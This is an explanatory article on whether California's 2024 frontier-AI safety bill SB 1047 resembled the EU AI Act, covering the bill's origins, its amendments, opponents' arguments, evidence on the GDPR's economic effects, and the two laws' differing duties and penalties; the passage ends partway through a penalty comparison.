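# The claim that SB 1047 would bring European-style AI overregulation to California

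## SB 1047 and the EU AI Act: what each was and how it came about

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Some opponents said it would bring European-style technology regulation to California, along with the economic stagnation they blame on such regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so it never took effect.

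SB 1047's nearest European counterpart is the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, four weeks before the California legislature's final votes. Opponents of SB 1047 claimed both that the bill resembled European law and that such a law would harm California's AI industry. The origins of the two texts are relevant mainly to the first claim.

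### Compute, frontier models and the Brussels effect

A developer trains an AI model by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters. Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications this takes. By a common rule of thumb, a language model's training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations.

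A frontier model is one of the most capable general models of its time, and usually one of those trained with the most compute. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for an April 2024 hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), gave OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra as examples.

Both the California bill and the European law use compute, which appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, argued in the same analysis that a model's average performance rises predictably with compute, though its performance on any single task is harder to foresee. The largest models then used about 10^25 operations, and he thought it prudent to begin testing for dangerous abilities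 at ten times that amount. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that size is a poor measure of risk, since a small model can be more dangerous than a large one, and that any such threshold would be obsolete within a year.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. Sometimes companies adopt the rules worldwide because following one set of practices is cheaper than following two, and sometimes other governments copy them. The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018 and binds companies anywhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU. Microsoft announced that month that it would extend the law's main rights to its customers worldwide. In June 2018 California passed its Consumer Privacy Act, which, like the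 GDPR, lets people see and delete the data that companies hold on them.

California's privacy act is a less clear case of copying the GDPR than the dates suggest. It grew out of a ballot initiative by a San Francisco property developer. It also works differently, because the GDPR requires a company to have a legal ground before it processes any personal data, while the California act mostly lets people opt out of the sale of their data. Data Center Knowledge's *California Lawmaker Unveils Landmark AI Bill* placed the act instead in a California tradition of setting rules, for goods from chemicals to cars, that then serve as national and even international standards. Wiener saw his AI bill the same way. He told Albergotti (2024), in *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI*, that the state had stepped in on privacy and net neutrality when the federal government failed to, and that it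 sets a standard for other states.

Even then, it was doubtful that AI rules would spread as privacy rules had. In *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, Daniel Zhang of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI told Andrews that a "Brussels or Sacramento effect" was less likely for AI, and pointed to the different approaches of Singapore, Japan and China.

### From a placeholder to a bill

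Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, published a first outline in September 2023 as SB 294. It was an intent bill, a placeholder that lawmakers publish to collect comments, and it could not advance that year. His office's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, already describes most of what followed. The amount of computing power used to train a model would determine whether the bill's duties applied. Frontier companies would disclose which dangers they test for and how they would respond to warning signs. Cloud providers would have to know who their largest customers were, and the state would build a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and small firms. Wiener's office consulted the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, among others.

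The full bill, SB 1047, followed on 7 February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California. It would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models ("covered models") to write and follow a safety and security protocol, a plan of tests and safeguards against "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

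The bill met little opposition in the Senate. According to the action log in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), three Senate committees approved it with no votes against, and the full Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May. Opposition grew over the summer. The Assembly's privacy committee approved the bill 8 to 0 in June, its judiciary committee 9 to 1 in July and its appropriations committee 11 to 3 on 15 August. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August. Because the Assembly had changed the text, the Senate had to vote again, and approved it 30 to 9 the next day. Wiener's press releases give slightly different counts (49 to 15 and 29 to 9), probably because members can add or change votes after the roll call.

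### What changed in August

The legislature printed twelve versions of SB 1047 between February and September 2024, and many criticisms of the bill describe text that lawmakers later rewrote. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces the committee analyses and the official digests of successive versions, from which the main provisions can be dated.

| | March 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024 (final) |
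|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | Reasonably exclude dangerous capabilities, or train under special safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid such risk |
| State oversight | New Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | The Division, moved to the Government Operations Agency under a five-member board | No Division; the Agency issues regulations, which a nine-member board must approve |
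| Proof of compliance | Certification to the Division, under penalty of perjury | Certification to the Division, under penalty of perjury | Statement to the Attorney General, without the perjury penalty |
| Outside audits | No fixed date | From 2028 | From 2026 |

Wiener announced the largest set of changes on 15 August, and they appear in the 19 August version. Andrews reported that many of them followed suggestions from Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would have covered. Calvin wrote the fullest explanation, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, so it presents the changes favorably.

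The first change concerned perjury. Under the earlier text, a company officer who knowingly certified something false could have faced criminal prosecution. The final text created no new criminal liability, though existing California law on false documents submitted to a public agency would still have applied. Y Combinator, a startup investor, had promoted the idea that developers could go to jail simply for failing to foresee misuse of their software. That idea has no basis in the final text, and it overstated even the earlier one because, as Brookings pointed out, perjury in California requires a person to declare something true while knowing it to be false.

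The second change removed the Frontier Model Division, the new regulator that critics had attacked as bureaucracy. The Division's three main tasks, updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors, went to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency. The August text kept the Board of Frontier Models and enlarged it from five members to nine. Some accounts say the board replaced the Division, which is not quite right, because the board had been in the bill since June.

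The third change was that a developer would have to show "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance". The older phrase could suggest a kind of guarantee about the model. Reasonable care is the ordinary test in negligence law, which requires the precautions a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. A court would have looked at the quality of the developer's protocol and of its investigation of risks, and a harm nobody could have foreseen would not by itself have put the developer in breach.

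Several smaller amendments also eased the bill. The state could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers had to record their specific tests before release rather than before training. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing power to fine-tune an existing covered model (train it further on new data) had no duties as a developer. But some of the August changes made the bill stricter. The final text brought outside audits forward by two years, made the rules for auditors binding, and required companies to publish their safety protocols with sensitive parts redacted. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) records that some supporters nonetheless thought the result was watered down.

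### The bill's stated model

Wiener presented his bill as drawing on US policy, not as a Californian version of the EU AI Act. KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills* reported on 16 February 2024 that he said it drew heavily on President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. The release that introduced the bill, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, cites Biden's order, federal work on AI standards and an order by Governor Newsom, but does not mention Europe.

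The text of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), supports him on the numbers. Section 4.2(b) set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, above which companies had to report to the federal government on their models. SB 1047 adopted the same figure, as the Senate Judiciary Committee noted. The bill also closely follows the order in defining a computing cluster as machines linked by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

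The bill's design owed less to Biden. SB 294 had set out the compute trigger, the safety plans and the checks on cloud customers about seven weeks before he signed the order. The order also required less of companies. It made them tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results, while SB 1047 would have required them to run tests and protect their models against theft, and would have let the Attorney General sue them. Wiener told Albergotti that an executive order "has its limits" and that only a statute could make safety standards reliably binding. He also had another source in mind, the voluntary safety promises AI companies had already made. When the bill passed in August, his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* described it as turning those promises into law.

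European rules did have some influence on SB 1047. When the Senate Judiciary Committee chose a definition of artificial intelligence in April 2024, it compared American wording with that of the EU AI Act and of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries whose definition the EU had largely adopted. The chosen definition blends the American and international versions. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) cited the EU's "comparable" compute threshold while arguing that California should be able to revise its own. The resulting amendment required the state to consider widely accepted national and international standards when revising the threshold.

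These borrowed terms and the cross-reference do not make the European law the bill's model. ECIPE's *Empires of Exceptionalism*, a brief from a Brussels think tank, describes the bill as setting requirements for developers of large models "following the new regulations in the European Union". That phrase is fair if "following" means only that the European law came first, but the documents from Sacramento do not support the claim that California based the bill on the European law.

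### How the EU AI Act came about

The European Commission, the EU's executive, modelled its AI law on the EU's product-safety rules and did not design it as a law on frontier models. It proposed the law on 21 April 2021, more than a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under the product-safety rules, which govern goods such as machinery and toys, a manufacturer shows that a product meets set requirements before selling it, and affixes a CE mark to declare that it does. The Commission sorted uses of AI by their risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, and attached heavier duties to riskier uses. The duties depended on what a system was for, so a program that ranks job applicants would face strict rules whatever its size.

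General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly, because a single model can write poems, screen job applicants or answer medical questions. The original proposal had no separate rules for them. The member states' governments, which must agree on EU laws with the European Parliament, began working on this gap before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and their joint position that December included some provisions on general-purpose AI. After ChatGPT's release, the subject became central to the negotiations. In June 2023 the Parliament voted for duties on the developers of "foundation models", its term for large models that others build upon.

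Some Europeans also worried then that such rules would hold back industry. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy pressed for developers of foundation models to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France had a promising AI company in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. Negotiators settled on binding but tiered duties that December. The Parliament approved the law in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the governments gave their final approval on 21 May, the same day the California Senate first passed SB 1047.

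The finished law has four layers. The first bans a short list of practices, including social scoring of citizens and AI that manipulates people in harmful ways. The second covers high-risk AI systems, meaning those used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. These must meet requirements for things such as data quality, documentation and human oversight before they can be sold. The third imposes transparency duties on certain other systems, so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. The fourth, which was added late, sets basic duties for nearly all general-purpose models and further safety duties for those that pose "systemic risk".

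SB 1047 corresponds only to that last layer, and mainly to its upper tier. The bill contained no rules on hiring software, credit scoring or chatbot labels, which make up much of what European companies complain about in the AI Act. In August 2024, no one in Sacramento could yet observe how the European law worked in practice, because its first prohibitions were to apply from February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Predictions about its economic effects therefore had to rest on older European laws, above all the GDPR.

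## Who compared the bill to European regulation in 2024, and their argument

Opponents of SB 1047 compared it with European regulation in 2024, but the comparison was a small part of their campaign. The clearest examples, from August and September, are letters from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, from Representative Zoe Lofgren and from a coalition of eight groups, and an opinion article by the policy analyst Adam Thierer. At its fullest, the argument was that the bill followed EU law, that EU law had left Europe with a weak technology sector, and that California should therefore expect stagnation too.

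Most opponents relied on other objections. Two days before the veto, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed the four most significant false claims about the bill, and none of them involved Europe. The campaign page of the industry group Chamber of Progress, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, does not mention Europe either. Jess Miers, a law professor who had worked for the group, predicted stagnation in *SB 1047: California's Recipe For AI Stagnation*, also without referring to Europe. She expected developers to build smaller models to stay under the bill's threshold, and to test them less for fear of recording problems.

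### European officials in Sacramento

Discussion of Europe began with California's AI bills as a group. In February 2024, Gerard de Graaf, who heads the office the EU opened in San Francisco in 2022, told a California Assembly committee that his colleagues in Brussels were following the Assembly's bills closely. He also testified that the EU wanted to set the global standard for AI rules, as it had for privacy (Miller, 2024, *US states building on EU framework for AI regulation*).

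In March, Carl Szabo told the news agency AFP that California's lawmakers were taking "essentially, a European approach", which he summed up as "we must ban the technology". Szabo is general counsel of NetChoice, a trade association that campaigns for light regulation of technology. He was talking about a group of at least 30 bills, and neither he nor AFP named SB 1047 in the story, which eNCA published as *California looks to Europe to rein in AI*. Szabo's summary also misdescribes the EU AI Act, which allows most uses of AI, some of them under conditions. Dana Rao, general counsel of the software company Adobe, told AFP that his company felt good about the Act's final form.

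De Graaf gave the estimate that later made the comparison look official. CalMatters interviewed him in May for an article that Piedmont Exedra republished. In April he had met the legislators behind three bills in Sacramento, on at least the sixth trip that he or other EU officials had made there in two months. The bills were SB 1047; AB 2930, which dealt with discrimination by automated decision systems; and AB 3211, which would have required watermarks on AI-generated images and video. He said the three together were "probably at 70-80% of what we cover in the AI Act". A week later Miller gave De Graaf's estimate as about 80 percent.

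De Graaf did not say how much each bill contributed. Most of the overlap probably came from AB 2930, which covered some of the same ground as the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, and AB 3211, which resembled its labelling rules. His estimate is therefore of little use for judging SB 1047 alone, and it was outdated within months. According to KQED's *How California Lawmakers AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*, AB 2930's author withdrew it after a Senate committee had limited it to employment, and the Senate never took up AB 3211. Only SB 1047 reached the governor.

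### Investors and a member of Congress

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) did not use the European argument at first. In June it published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, a long interview in which one of its partners, Midha (2024), predicted that start-ups would move to "more AI-friendly states or countries" and that legal risk would crush open-source research. He never mentioned Europe or the EU. He named one European company, the French developer Mistral, as an example of how open models help everyone else.

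Y Combinator sent lawmakers its own letter that month, with more than a hundred signatures. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* summarizes the letter's objections about liability, the compute threshold, the shutdown requirement and vague wording. In that article, ITPro and Gregor Hofer, the head of two speech-technology companies, draw the parallel with Europe. Hofer compared the reactions to the two laws rather than their texts, saying that businesses in both places feared for innovation and competitiveness.

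Wiener then gave a16z an opportunity to criticize the bill when he answered both investors in a letter on 1 July. A website supporting the bill carries the letter as Safe Secure AI's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). Y Combinator had complained that the bill's definition of an AI model was so broad that it might cover Google's search algorithm. Wiener replied, as reassurance, that both houses of the legislature had agreed on the definition "in close consultation with officials from the European Union", so that it would harmonize with the AI Act's.

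Jaikumar Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal officer, treated Wiener's remark as a concession in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the firm's fourteen-page reply dated 2 August. He wrote that the bill "follows the EU AI Act in significant ways", but his only example was the definition of AI. This was weak evidence that the laws were alike, because a shared definition settles which technology a law covers, while the rest of the text sets the duties.

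For more concrete economic evidence, Ramaswamy pointed to Apple and Meta, which had both just announced that they would keep some AI products out of the EU because of its regulations. He argued that developers might cut California out in the same way. Five days later, Lofgren, a Democrat from San Jose and the senior member of her party on the House science committee, warned in a letter to Wiener that companies might incorporate elsewhere or simply not release models in California (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that this was "not entirely speculative" because Meta had decided to withhold advanced models from Europe over its "precautionary rules".

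Both examples are real, but neither company blamed the AI Act. Apple was worried about the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that forces the largest platforms to open their systems to rivals. Meta complained that regulators would not say clearly whether it could train models on Europeans' posts under the GDPR. SB 1047 contained nothing like either rule. The two cases do show that large companies will withhold or delay products when a law makes release risky, as Lofgren's argument needed, but they don't show how companies would react to a duty to test for catastrophic harm.

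Wiener answered Lofgren on 11 August in Safe Secure AI's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), but did not discuss her European example. He argued that leaving California would not help a company, because the bill applied to any developer doing business there, wherever it was based. Ramaswamy had already disputed this. He wrote that the text did not mention doing business in the state and that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders, so a developer could escape the bill by moving. Under Wiener's reading, a company could avoid the law only by giving up the California market, while under Ramaswamy's it could move its training work to another state and keep selling to Californians.

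Lofgren's letter also shows how loosely the comparison fitted the bill. She warned Wiener about European results, but she criticized SB 1047 for concentrating on hypothetical catastrophes while neglecting discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes. The EU AI Act has rules on discrimination and deepfakes, so she was in effect faulting the bill for leaving out part of what Europe had regulated.

The largest AI companies focused their arguments mainly on California and the United States. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) quotes Meta's warning that the bill would deter innovation in the state and Google's prediction that it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Google's prediction didn't name any other jurisdiction. In *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), dated 21 August, OpenAI stressed its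 support for federal regulation. Meta addressed its complaints about Europe to EU leaders in an open letter that September, joined by Ericsson and Spotify. The letter, described in GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws*, said that Europe had become less competitive and less innovative than other regions.

### The coalition letter and its use of de Graaf

On 27 August, the day before the Assembly passed the bill, eight groups asked Governor Newsom to veto it. The signatories included NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, the Bay Area Council and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. Their request, published in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), contains the fullest comparison any organized group made between the bill and European regulation. The groups said the August amendments left the main fault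 in place because the bill still regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

The passage on Europe is only a few sentences long. The groups wrote that the bill would turn California away from competition and openness and "towards policies that would cause stagnation". They said that de Graaf had "explicitly referred to SB 1047 as essential to aligning California's AI policy with Europe's". They argued that Europe had failed to build a vibrant technology sector because of a succession of harmful laws, and that California "should not follow Europe's tech-skeptical lead". They added that some of the bill's mandates exceeded those of the EU AI Act.

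The groups cite the May CalMatters article for de Graaf's statement, but he does not say this in it, and the word "essential" does not appear there. His estimate covers three bills together, and the article describes Wiener's only as "a bill to regulate generative AI". The groups could fairly have said that a European official considered SB 1047 one of three bills that together would bring California close to the AI Act. KQED supports that version, reporting after the session that EU officials had flagged the three bills as key. By applying his remark about three bills to SB 1047 alone, the groups made the bill's link to Brussels look much stronger than de Graaf had.

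Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, went further on 28 September, the day before the veto. In an article in The Hill, which R Street reprinted as *Eurocrats plot to hobble US AI leadership on our own shores*, he accused the EU of using its San Francisco office to pressure American firms. He wrote that SB 1047 "proposes EU-style bureaucratic controls" and would leave innovators squeezed between Brussels and Sacramento, "a recipe for stagnation". He did not name any provision of the bill that came from Europe. His evidence was that Wiener had welcomed the EU office to San Francisco before sponsoring the bill and that California had earlier imitated European privacy law, but neither fact bears on what SB 1047 would have required.

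The verb "Europeanize" seems to be a later summary of these arguments, not a slogan of the 2024 campaign. The nearest equivalents come from Thierer's testimony to Congress in 2025, when the subject had become state AI laws in general. In *Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"* (Thierer, 2025), he warned of the "European-ification" of American technology policy, pointing to more than 1,000 AI-related bills introduced in under five months. In September 2025, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, he urged Congress to stop the "Europeanization" of that policy, and defined the European model as "regulate-first" and the American one as "try-first". SB 1047 would fit the "regulate-first" definition because it required a safety plan before training began, but so would many laws with no connection to Europe.

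### Likeness welcomed and denied

Some Europeans saw a resemblance and were pleased. Kai Zenner, who worked on the AI Act as an adviser to Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, told Davies (2024), in *A big win for the EU?*, that the bill would be a big win for the EU and would help align rules worldwide. He called it "a good update of the EU approach from 2023" that took account of newer technical developments. This suggests he thought California had improved on the European model, with more detailed rules for foundation models. His view is good evidence that someone who knew the AI Act well recognized its approach in the bill, but it does not establish that Wiener took anything from the Act.

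Risto Uuk leads EU research at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI. He told Davies that the European idea of systemic risk was broader than SB 1047's critical harm because it also covers things like structural discrimination. He also rejected the economic objection. Companies already faced rules in Europe and China, and he thought similar rules in California would make international business easier. De Graaf had made a similar argument in May, telling Miller that "it's bad rules that stifle innovation".

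Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute thought SB 1047 was unlike European regulation and wished it were closer. She told KQED that California's legislators were certainly not "trying to match what Europe has in this legislation". She wanted limits on present harms, such as facial recognition in criminal investigations, and thought SB 1047 had drawn attention away from them. Her criticism and Zenner's praise can both be right, because she compared the bill with the whole AI Act and he compared it with the Act's rules for foundation models.

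After the veto, the Brussels think tank ECIPE argued that the AI Act had been an inspiration, "or even some form of peer pressure", for California's legislators, but that the bill was much narrower than the Act. Its analysts thought the European law made sense mainly as a response to European problems, such as the risk that member states would pass conflicting laws. This argument against copying Europe doesn't depend on European rules causing stagnation.

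### Did regulation cause Europe's technology gap?

The coalition gave no source for its claim that regulation had held back European technology. Thierer pointed out that 19 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American, and named the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act as costly mandates. Two of these laws are too recent to explain the gap. The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, applied in full only from February 2024, and none of the AI Act's duties had yet taken effect. Economists had already studied the GDPR, and some of their findings support the critics.

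In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect in May 2018. Relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. The study covers only the law's first months, and because it compares the two regions, it cannot distinguish money that investors withheld from money they moved to the United States.

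Janssen, Kesler and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They found that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half. This is the best evidence that a European technology law reduced innovation. It is weaker evidence on why Europe trails America, because the GDPR also applies to American developers with European users.

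The timing also counts against the GDPR as the main cause. Amazon was founded in 1994, Google in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, and all three dominated their markets well before the GDPR took effect in 2018. German students had their own social network, StudiVZ, but it lost to Facebook largely because people join the network their friends already use. Europe had privacy rules in those years under a 1995 directive, but regulators enforced them much less strictly.

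Three weeks before the veto, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report that supported the critics' argument. In *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), written for the European Commission, he found that only four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European. He counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He cited the AI Act's extra duties for models above a compute threshold, the part of the Act closest to SB 1047, as an example of excessive precaution.

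Besides regulation, Draghi blamed a single market still divided along national lines and a shortage of risk capital. The EU accounted for 5% of the venture capital funds raised worldwide, he reported, against 52% for the United States. Nearly 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Draghi does not estimate how much of the gap each cause explains. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise cites Europe's limited AI industry and financing as reasons to doubt that it can match its regulatory power with leadership in technology.

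Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who named the Brussels effect, made the opposing case in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She argues that four other differences matter more than digital regulation:

- A European start-up that wants to grow must deal with many languages and 27 national legal systems.
- European companies depend more on bank loans, which banks rarely give to young firms without assets.
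- Bankruptcy law in many European countries makes it harder for a founder who has failed to try again.
- The United States attracts more of the world's engineers and entrepreneurs.

Her argument is about the main causes, so it is compatible with the findings on the GDPR. A law can reduce the number of deals and apps in Europe without being the main reason that companies like Google are American. California House Democrats later cited her article when they opposed a ten-year federal ban on enforcing state AI laws.

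None of Bradford's four handicaps applies to California. In May 2024 CalMatters reported, citing the start-up tracker Crunchbase, that Bay Area companies had raised more AI investment over the previous eight months than the rest of the world combined. Even a law that closely copied the AI Act would have left California's advantages in place.

The GDPR figures do not apply well to SB 1047 either. The GDPR covers almost any business that handles personal data, and its fixed costs burden small firms most, while SB 1047 applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train, or $10 million to fine-tune. Ramaswamy objected in a16z's letter that many AI start-ups had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But the bill's threshold was based on the cost of the computing power used to train a single model, which is usually much less than a company's total funding.

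Wiener and Ramaswamy also disagreed about what California's history showed. Wiener pointed out that opponents had predicted an exodus when the state passed its privacy law, and that San Francisco "came roaring back". Ramaswamy replied that California ranked only ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, and that San Francisco and San Jose had both lost technology jobs that year. Neither man's evidence isolates the effect of regulation, since technology companies were laying off staff across the country in 2023 and AI drove much of San Francisco's recovery. California's record shows that a state can have a strict privacy law and still lead the world in AI, but not how the industry would have done without the law.

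## How the two laws differed in scope, duties and penalties

The coalition that asked Newsom for a veto wrote that some of SB 1047's mandates exceeded those of the EU AI Act. This is correct for developers of the largest models, because the bill would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and the Act requires neither for general-purpose models. In most other respects the European law is stricter. It covers far more companies, its compute threshold is a tenth of the bill's, and it allows fines based on worldwide turnover even when no one has been harmed.

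The table compares the bill's final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), with the Act as the EU adopted it that year.

| | SB 1047 (final text) | EU AI Act (as adopted) |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost; fine-tunes of these using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | AI uses across the economy, sorted by risk; general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations |
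| Harms in view | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage from listed causes, or comparable harms | Harm to health, safety, fundamental rights and society |
| Safety plan | Written protocol before training, published with redactions | Risk assessment and mitigation for the most capable models |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop training and all copies it controls | No such duty for models |
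| Release | Banned if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | No fixed bar for models; the Commission can request withdrawal |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None required for models |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Cloud companies | Must identify and check customers who use enough compute to train a covered model | No such duty |
| Copyright and training data | Nothing | Copyright policy and public summary of training content |
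| Largest fines | 10% of the model's compute cost, then 30%, only after harm or an imminent threat | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for model providers; 7% or €35 million for banned uses |
| Enforcer | Attorney General, through the courts | European Commission for models, national authorities for most other AI |

### Scope

SB 1047 covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Some summaries replace the "and" with "or", which makes the bill look much broader. For example, if 10^26 operations cost $75 million, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would cost $90 million. It would be covered under the misquoted version but not under the actual bill. The mistake may come from an early draft, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*.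 That draft covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model likely to perform about as well as one.

From 2027, the Government Operations Agency could have changed the compute threshold every year, but not the $100 million cost floor, which would have risen only with inflation. Even if the agency had lowered the threshold to the European figure, the law would still not have covered developers of cheaper models.

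The AI Act sorts most AI by its use, but it also takes the size of models into account, contrary to some accounts. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also use compute to decide which models count as general-purpose. The usual test is more than 10^23 training operations, plus the ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video. The Act's basic duties for models therefore begin at about a thousandth of SB 1047's compute threshold.

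The European threshold is also more flexible. The Commission can add a smaller model to the systemic-risk group if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A provider (the Act's word for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) can also argue that its large model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The guidelines make this difficult because the provider has to supply the evidence, its duties continue while the Commission decides, and it cannot rely on safeguards it has added.

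SB 1047's final text had no such exemption. Earlier versions included a "limited duty exemption" for models whose developers could rule out dangerous abilities, but in June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing it. The developer of a very large but harmless model would still have had to write a protocol and hire an auditor.

### Duties

Most of SB 1047's duties began before training. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and have a safety and security protocol in place. The protocol had to describe what tests the developer would run and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. "Full shutdown" meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control, so a developer that had published its model's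 weights (its trained parameters) would not have had to switch off other people's copies.

Before releasing the model, or using it internally for anything beyond training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep records that let others repeat the tests. SB 1047 would have barred the developer from releasing or using the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have had to publish the auditor's report with sensitive parts redacted.

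Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out duties similar to the core of SB 1047. Providers of models with systemic risk must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware secure. A developer that released a model without reducing its risks would break either law, but the limit is less definite in Europe because Article 55 does not say how much remaining risk should stop a release. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. SB 1047 would have left the first decision about release to the developer, and the Attorney General could have sued if it chose badly.

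The two laws also differ in which incidents developers must report. SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours from learning of an incident to report it, and covered incidents that only increased the risk of critical harm. The theft of model weights could have counted, even if the thief had not yet used them. Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* gives the European definition of a serious incident, which is one that has led to harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

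SB 1047 also applied to cloud companies. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the company had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and purpose, keep those records for seven years, and be able to cut the customer off. The AI Act places no comparable duty on cloud companies.

The Act contains duties that SB 1047 lacked. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

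SB 1047 had no counterpart to the Act's rules for high-risk systems, though some of those rules resemble the bill's shutdown and audit requirements in form. Under the Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to stop it, and an independent body must check some products, such as many medical devices, before sale. These rules apply to finished systems in sensitive uses, while SB 1047's requirements applied to the underlying model.

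### Penalties

The California Attorney General could have asked a court for a civil penalty against a developer only if the developer's violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for any later one. Cloud companies would have faced much smaller penalties, starting at $50,000.

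The European Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An intentional or negligent breach is enough, even if it causes no harm, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, gives the maximum for banned practices as 7% or €35 million.

Take a developer that spent $150 million on computing power for a model and has a worldwide turnover of $10 billion:

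- Under SB 1047, the first harmful violation could have cost it up to $15 million, and each later one up to $45 million.
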